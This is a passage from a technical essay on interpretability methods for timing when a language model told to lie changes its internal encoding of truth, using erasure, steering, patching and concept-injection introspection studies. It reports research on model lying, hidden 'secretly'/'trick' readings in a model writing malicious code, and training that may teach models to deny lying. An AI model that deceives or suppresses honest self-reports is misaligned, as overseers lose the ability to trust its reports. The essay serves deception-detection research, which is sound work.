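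| | Undoing the change removes the later distinction | The later distinction remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Erasing the early distinction prevents the change** | An early distinction drives the change, and the change helps to produce a later distinction | The distinction drives the change and does not depend on it |
| **The change still occurs** | The change produces the later distinction | Each has its own source in the instruction, or both interventions failed |

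If the distinction first appears after the change, there is nothing to erase beforehand and only the second experiment applies.

The table uses invented results to show how to read the first experiment. The model lies on 90 per cent of 400 lying prompts before erasure and on 89 per cent after a random direction is erased. The table also gives the margin per question at a later layer, which is about 2 when the encoding of truth is unchanged and about −2 when it has reversed.

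| | Lies when told to lie | Margin under the lying instruction | Correct answers when told to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90% | −1.8 | 97% |
| Random direction erased | 89% | −1.8 | 97% |
| Distinction erased, result A | 88% | −1.7 | 97% |
| Distinction erased, result B | 40% | 0.5 | 96% |
| Distinction erased, result C | 40% | −1.7 | 96% |
| Distinction erased, result D | 40% | 0.1 | 55% |

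In result A, erasing the distinction has no more effect than erasing a random direction. If the answers are independent, the standard error of each rate is about 1.6 points, so a one-point difference is within sampling error. The model may not use the distinction, or it may use a nonlinear trace that the erasure missed. Sion warns that a failed detection is evidence only about the instrument and the cases tested, and the same is true of a failed intervention.

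The other three results have the same lying rate but different explanations. Every statement has only two possible answers, so a model that could no longer tell which answer was true would still give false answers about half the time. This probably explains result D, in which honest answers are barely better than chance. In result B, the model still answers honestly when told to, and its margin is what we would expect if the reversal persisted on 40 per cent of the prompts and disappeared on the rest (0.4 × −1.8 + 0.6 × 2.0 ≈ 0.5). This is good evidence that the distinction drives the change. In result C, the model lies less often although the change is still there, so the distinction affects the answer in some other way.

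### Steering and patching

Erasure tests whether the model needs the distinction, and steering tests whether adding it is enough. The researcher adds a multiple of δ to the activations in an honest run,

h′ = h + αδ

and observes whether the model begins to lie and whether the encoding of truth changes. With α = 1, the average honest activation moves to the average lying one. With α = 10 it moves far beyond anything the network normally produces, and the result may reflect how the network handles abnormal inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) in which interventions pushed activations outside their normal distribution and activated hidden pathways. One steering experiment is not enough even within the normal range, since the same vector can have opposite effects in different conversations, as Lampinen and colleagues found.

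Erasure can create abnormal activations too. If the component along u is near −1 in honest runs and near +1 in lying runs, erasing it sets it to 0, a value that hardly any prompt produces. It is safer to set the component to its honest average, −1, because a lying run then receives a value that is common in honest runs.

The network can also compensate for an intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup components, which are normally dormant but become active when an earlier component is disabled. These components could keep the lying rate at 88 per cent even if the model ordinarily relies on the distinction. To check for this, the researcher can measure the change at every layer after the erasure. If the change is missing at layer 12 and returns by layer 20, later layers have probably compensated.

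Activation patching avoids some abnormal values by using an activation that the network produced in another run. But replacing the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two runs, so it can't isolate the distinction. Yang and colleagues' patching of attention heads has the same limitation. Patching only one direction is more specific, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can affect the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

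Their argument needs only two coordinates. Suppose that the first is −1 in honest runs and +1 in lying runs, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in both, but later layers would reverse the answer if it rose to 1. Replacing the whole honest activation, (−1, 0), with the lying one, (1, 0), has no effect. Now the researcher patches only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patched activation is

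(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1 and the model lies. The direction v looked like a representation of lying because of its first coordinate, but it made the model lie through its second, which plays no part in lying in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a real model's MLP that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation.

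Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to detect such cases. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, −1), which moves the second coordinate equally far in the opposite direction.

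The danger is greatest when the researcher trains the direction to have a large effect. *Distributed alignment search* trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used its standard training objective on movie reviews in a small Qwen model, patching one direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective and trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input. They report this result across fourteen models.

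A study of lying should therefore compute the direction from the activations, for instance from δ, rather than train a direction to produce as many lies as possible. It should also report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same layer and token. If patching one direction raises the lying rate by 50 points and patching the whole activation raises it by 10, the 50-point figure overstates what that activation contributes to lying in an ordinary run.

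## Checking the method on a change made at a known layer

No one knows at which layer a model told to lie begins to encode truth differently, so researchers can't check an estimated onset against the true one. They can test the procedure on a change they make themselves. Suppose a researcher alters the activations at layer 15 while the model processes the prompt. The activations in layers 1 to 14 are then identical in altered and ordinary runs. An estimated onset at layer 11 would be a false alarm, and an estimate of layer 18 would be three layers late for a change of that size.

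The alteration has to be of the kind that the curve measures. Adding one vector to every activation leaves a truth probe's margin unchanged at that layer. To check the change curve, the researcher can instead reverse each activation's component along the honest truth direction u:

h′ = h − 2[u·(h − μ)] u

Here μ is the average activation. The change curve should then leave its baseline at exactly layer 15.

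When a researcher adds a vector at a known layer, a probe at that layer can tell altered runs from ordinary ones by reading the vector itself. That doesn't show that any later computation registers the change. *Concept injection* uses the model's own answer instead of an outside probe. The researcher adds a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, and asks the model whether it detects anything.

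### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey injected the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

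A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the model mentioned the concept, since a model that has started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. Models often missed weak injections, while strong ones made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

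Lindsey requires four things of a self-report before calling it introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
- **Grounding:** the description would change if the state changed.
- **Internality:** the state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the network represents a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. A model that begins "I am thinking about" and then has an impulse to say "love" doesn't meet this condition.

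Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the model's state and observes the answer. The rule about when the concept may appear helps establish internality. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition, the one closest to what the lying test is meant to detect.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

The model's answer comes out after the last layer, so it can't show when the network detected the injection. The *logit lens* gets a reading at earlier layers by applying the model's own output step to them:

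softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling that normally comes before the output, and W holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. At layer 50, the lens gives the probability the model would assign to "yes" if all later layers added nothing.

The researcher fits no weights to labels, so the lens cannot memorise prompts or learn to compare a statement's truth with the coming answer, as a trained probe might. But it detects only information already in the form that the output step uses. Suppose the row for "yes" is (1, 0), the row for "no" is (−1, 0), and the network represents an injection as the activation (0, 3). Ignoring the rescaling, the lens gives each word a probability of 50 per cent, so it misses the signal at this layer. If the next layer adds half of the second coordinate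 to the first, the activation becomes (1.5, 3) and the probability of "yes" rises to 95 per cent.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They injected a concept at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then removed the injection and asked about it in a second message, so the model could detect it only through what attention had stored about the earlier tokens.

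With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The lens showed a difference between injected and ordinary runs from about layer 48. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent after an injection, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across prompts, so a signal that is strong a few layers before the output can be barely detectable in the output itself.

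### Controls for saying "yes" and for guessing

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The usual control is to repeat the injection and ask a question whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to such questions in Opus 4.1.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got the opposite result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They injected a concept into one sentence and measured how much this raised the pre-softmax score of "YES" relative to "NO". After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", its apparent accuracy reached 97.3 per cent for the strongest injection at layer 0. But that injection raised the relative score by almost the same amount on the detection question (3.19) as on the control questions (3.22). Across 40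 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the injections were just making the model more likely to say "yes" to both kinds of question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with clear answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probability near zero hardly moves even when the underlying score does. A rise from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80, but the same multiplication would raise a control question from 0.001 to only 0.08 per cent. Their questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control because the average probability of "yes" starts near 50 per cent. It shifted by at most 8 points. Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under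 some prompts by more than the detection question. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect. The injection therefore seems to have some specific effect on the detection question, but part of the rise may come from general uncertainty.

Control questions can also resemble the detection question more closely. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They also asked whether the researcher had injected another model, whether the model now felt that it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. For injections at many layers, the models answered "yes" about another model as often as about themselves. Layer 30 of Qwen was one of the better layers, with an average detection rate of 53.9 per cent. At the highest injection strength at that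 layer, Qwen answered "yes" to the question about hands in 29 per cent of trials and to the one about the cow in 16.3 per cent. The detection rate was higher than any of the control rates at that layer, but reporting it alone would have overstated the effect.

Another solution is to ask a question that a bias towards "yes" can't help answer. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent by chance. These results show that the output depends on the disturbance's location and size. They don't show that the network represents the fact that a disturbance occurred, because an altered sentence might attract more attention, which would make its number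 a more likely answer.

Testing whether a model can name the injected concept needs its own controls, because a model that often gives the same wrong answer will seem to succeed whenever the researcher injects that concept. When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model choose from nine concepts, listed in a new order each time. With the explanatory prompt, the lens at layer 62 gave "programming" a probability of 99.7 per cent when that was the right answer, but the average for "programming" across all nine concepts was also high, at 43 per cent. The right concept received about 30 per cent on average, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

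Mutual information corrects for favourites of this kind, since a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Here it was 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the network recognises them. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

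### How many layers detection takes

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and traced how the model detected them. They broke the computation of each MLP into features, much as sparse autoencoders do for activations, and found two groups that mattered. "Evidence carriers" respond to injected vectors and are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection. "Gates", in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "No" by default. The carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to report a detection.

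When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test naming separately, they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced naming less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detection was best after injection in the middle layers, while naming improved as the injection moved towards the late layers.

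Lederman and Mahowald found a similar separation by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the later layers. Incorrect concept names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones could take more than 40. Detecting a change and identifying it are largely separate processes, so a researcher has to estimate an onset for each.

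Hahami and colleagues made an injection at layer 2 into one of five sentences and traced its effect through later layers. By layer 3, attention from the last token had already shifted towards the altered sentence, and all 32 heads in that layer showed their largest increase in attention there. The correct sentence number took much longer to appear in the logit lens. The lens's accuracy in identifying the sentence was 28 per cent at layer 4, where chance was 20 per cent, and rose to 60 per cent by layer 12 and 72 per cent by layer 20.

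| | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Macar and colleagues | Hahami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 64 | 62 | 32 |
| Injected layers | 21–42 | 37 | 2 |
| First reported response | about 48 | 38 | 3 |
| Layers where the answer forms | about 48–62 | 45–61 | 4–20 |

The three studies agree that the answer takes several layers to form after an injection, but they don't establish a fixed delay. When Macar and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with an injection at layer 29, the MLP in layer 45 again had the largest effect on detection, this time 16 layers after the injection instead of 8. In Gemma, the answer seems to depend on particular late layers, regardless of where the change was made. If the same is true of answers about lying, a model's report could form at layer 45 even if the distinction was available at layer 10.

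The studies disagree about the depth at which a model can detect an injection. Gemma detected injections best about 60 per cent of the way through its layers, and Opus 4.1 about two thirds of the way through, but Llama performed at chance on both of Hahami and colleagues' harder tasks when the injection came at about layer 15 of 32 or later. Hahami and colleagues suggest that too few layers remained to form an answer and that the network dampens the disturbance as it passes through. A shortage of layers is probably not the whole explanation, because an injection at layer 15 still leaves about as many layers as the signal from layer 2 needed.

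The difference may also come from which tokens the researchers altered. Lindsey kept injecting while the model answered, so the disturbance was present at the tokens that produced the report. Hahami and colleagues altered only one sentence, and attention in the remaining layers had to carry a trace of the change to the last token. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also confined their injection to earlier tokens, and their model could still detect it in the middle layers. They injected at 22 layers at once, which may have made the trace much stronger.

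### A lens that corrects for later layers

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the output. The *Jacobian lens* of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates what the later layers will do with an activation. For each layer, it takes the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in the activation on the final residual stream, at the same token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 ordinary texts gives a matrix J, and the reading becomes

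softmax(W · norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-coordinate example, J would include the later transfer of half the second coordinate to the first, so the lens would show 95 per cent "yes" straight away. J contains millions of numbers, but the researcher calculates them without labels for lying, so the lens still can't learn the experiment's prompts.

The lens averages effects over contexts, so if the second coordinate makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and "no" more likely in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it. The basic version also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token. For the timing of lying, the most serious limit is that readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the network. In Yang and colleagues' main model, the rotation occurs at about layer 9 of 32,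 so a distinction that came before it would fall in this part.

Some words that appear in the Jacobian lens seem to describe the model's own activity. When a trained Claude model played another character, "fictional" appeared in the readings of its responses. In a model that Gurnee and colleagues studied for its tendency to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Neither result required a probe trained on examples of role play or deception.

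These words could still reflect only the topic of the text. "Fictional" also appeared when a model processed invented scenarios in safety evaluations, so the word doesn't show whether the model is playing a part or reading about something made up. Gurnee and colleagues link the readings during role play to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They found that this stage gives the representations the assistant's point of view, which is some evidence that the words don't reflect topic alone.

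A direct test would use the same statements in the four-cell design and in stories where somebody else lies about them. If words such as "lie" or "pretend" appeared in both lying cells but not in the honest cells or the stories, the lens readings would reflect what the model is doing. The instruction should avoid those words, since the lens output might otherwise just repeat them. A reading of "false" would prove little, because the model is supposed to answer "false" in two of the four cells.

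### From injected vectors to lying

A model that detects an injected vector may detect only that something is abnormal. Gemma's gates respond to the size of a disturbance in many directions. For some pairs of concepts, injecting the difference between their vectors in either direction triggered a detection. The "apple" guesses also suggest that models can register a disturbance without identifying it.

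In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked models whether a researcher had injected a vector, manipulated the prompt or done nothing. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, models that could detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched prompt manipulations.

Unlike an injected vector, the change that occurs when a model lies or plays a role comes from the network's own computation. The activations may be normal for that situation, so a mechanism that responds to abnormal activations might not respond. Conversely, a model could fail to detect an injected vector and still encode that it is lying, because the instruction to lie gives it information that an injection doesn't.

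A preliminary experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues comes closer to a natural change than adding a vector does. They had a version of Qwen with emergent misalignment process the first part of a conversation, then let the ordinary model continue from the stored states. The probability of "yes" to the detection question rose by only 0.8 points on average, compared with 11.9 points on the ambiguous control questions. This is no evidence that the ordinary model detected the switch, though the misaligned model may have left little trace in such a short exchange.

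Lindsey's experiment on unintended outputs is more encouraging. When Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked about it, the model called the answer an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" at earlier tokens, the model accepted the word as its own. Its judgement therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. Checking an output against an earlier intention is closer to the question of sincerity than detecting a researcher's interference. This ability was most sensitive to injections at an earlier layer than the detection of injected "thoughts" was, so the relevant layer for one kind of self-report can't be inferred from another.

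Models can also fail to report things they have computed on their own, without any interference. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama-3.2 3B, found that probes could identify a user's age group with high accuracy, but the model usually answered "child" when asked. Steering the model towards the right group improved its answers. This may be partly because steering made the group's name a more likely output, but accuracy also rose when the model had to reply with a random code word instead of the group's name.

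A model may fail to report an injection because its late layers suppress the report. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied any injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection, then fell again in the late layers. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. Training may teach a model to deny having thoughts, and it could likewise teach a model to deny lying.

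The suppression may also help make reports accurate. Removing the refusal direction raised false claims of detection from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The version of Gemma without post-training claimed a detection in about 40 per cent of trials, with or without an injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, false claims rose to 97 per cent with the same document that had helped Qwen. So a strong "yes" in a middle layer counts as a detection only if it is weaker in matched runs without the change.

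An experiment midway between injection and ordinary lying could use δ, the average lying activation minus the average honest one. The researcher would add δ at its natural size while the model answers a prompt that doesn't tell it to lie, then remove δ and ask whether the answer was sincere. In control runs, the researcher would instead add an unrelated vector of the same size. If the model reported insincerity equally often in both cases, it would be responding to the disturbance in general. If it did so mainly after δ, its report would depend on something specific to the lying runs, even though it had no instruction to lie that it could reread.
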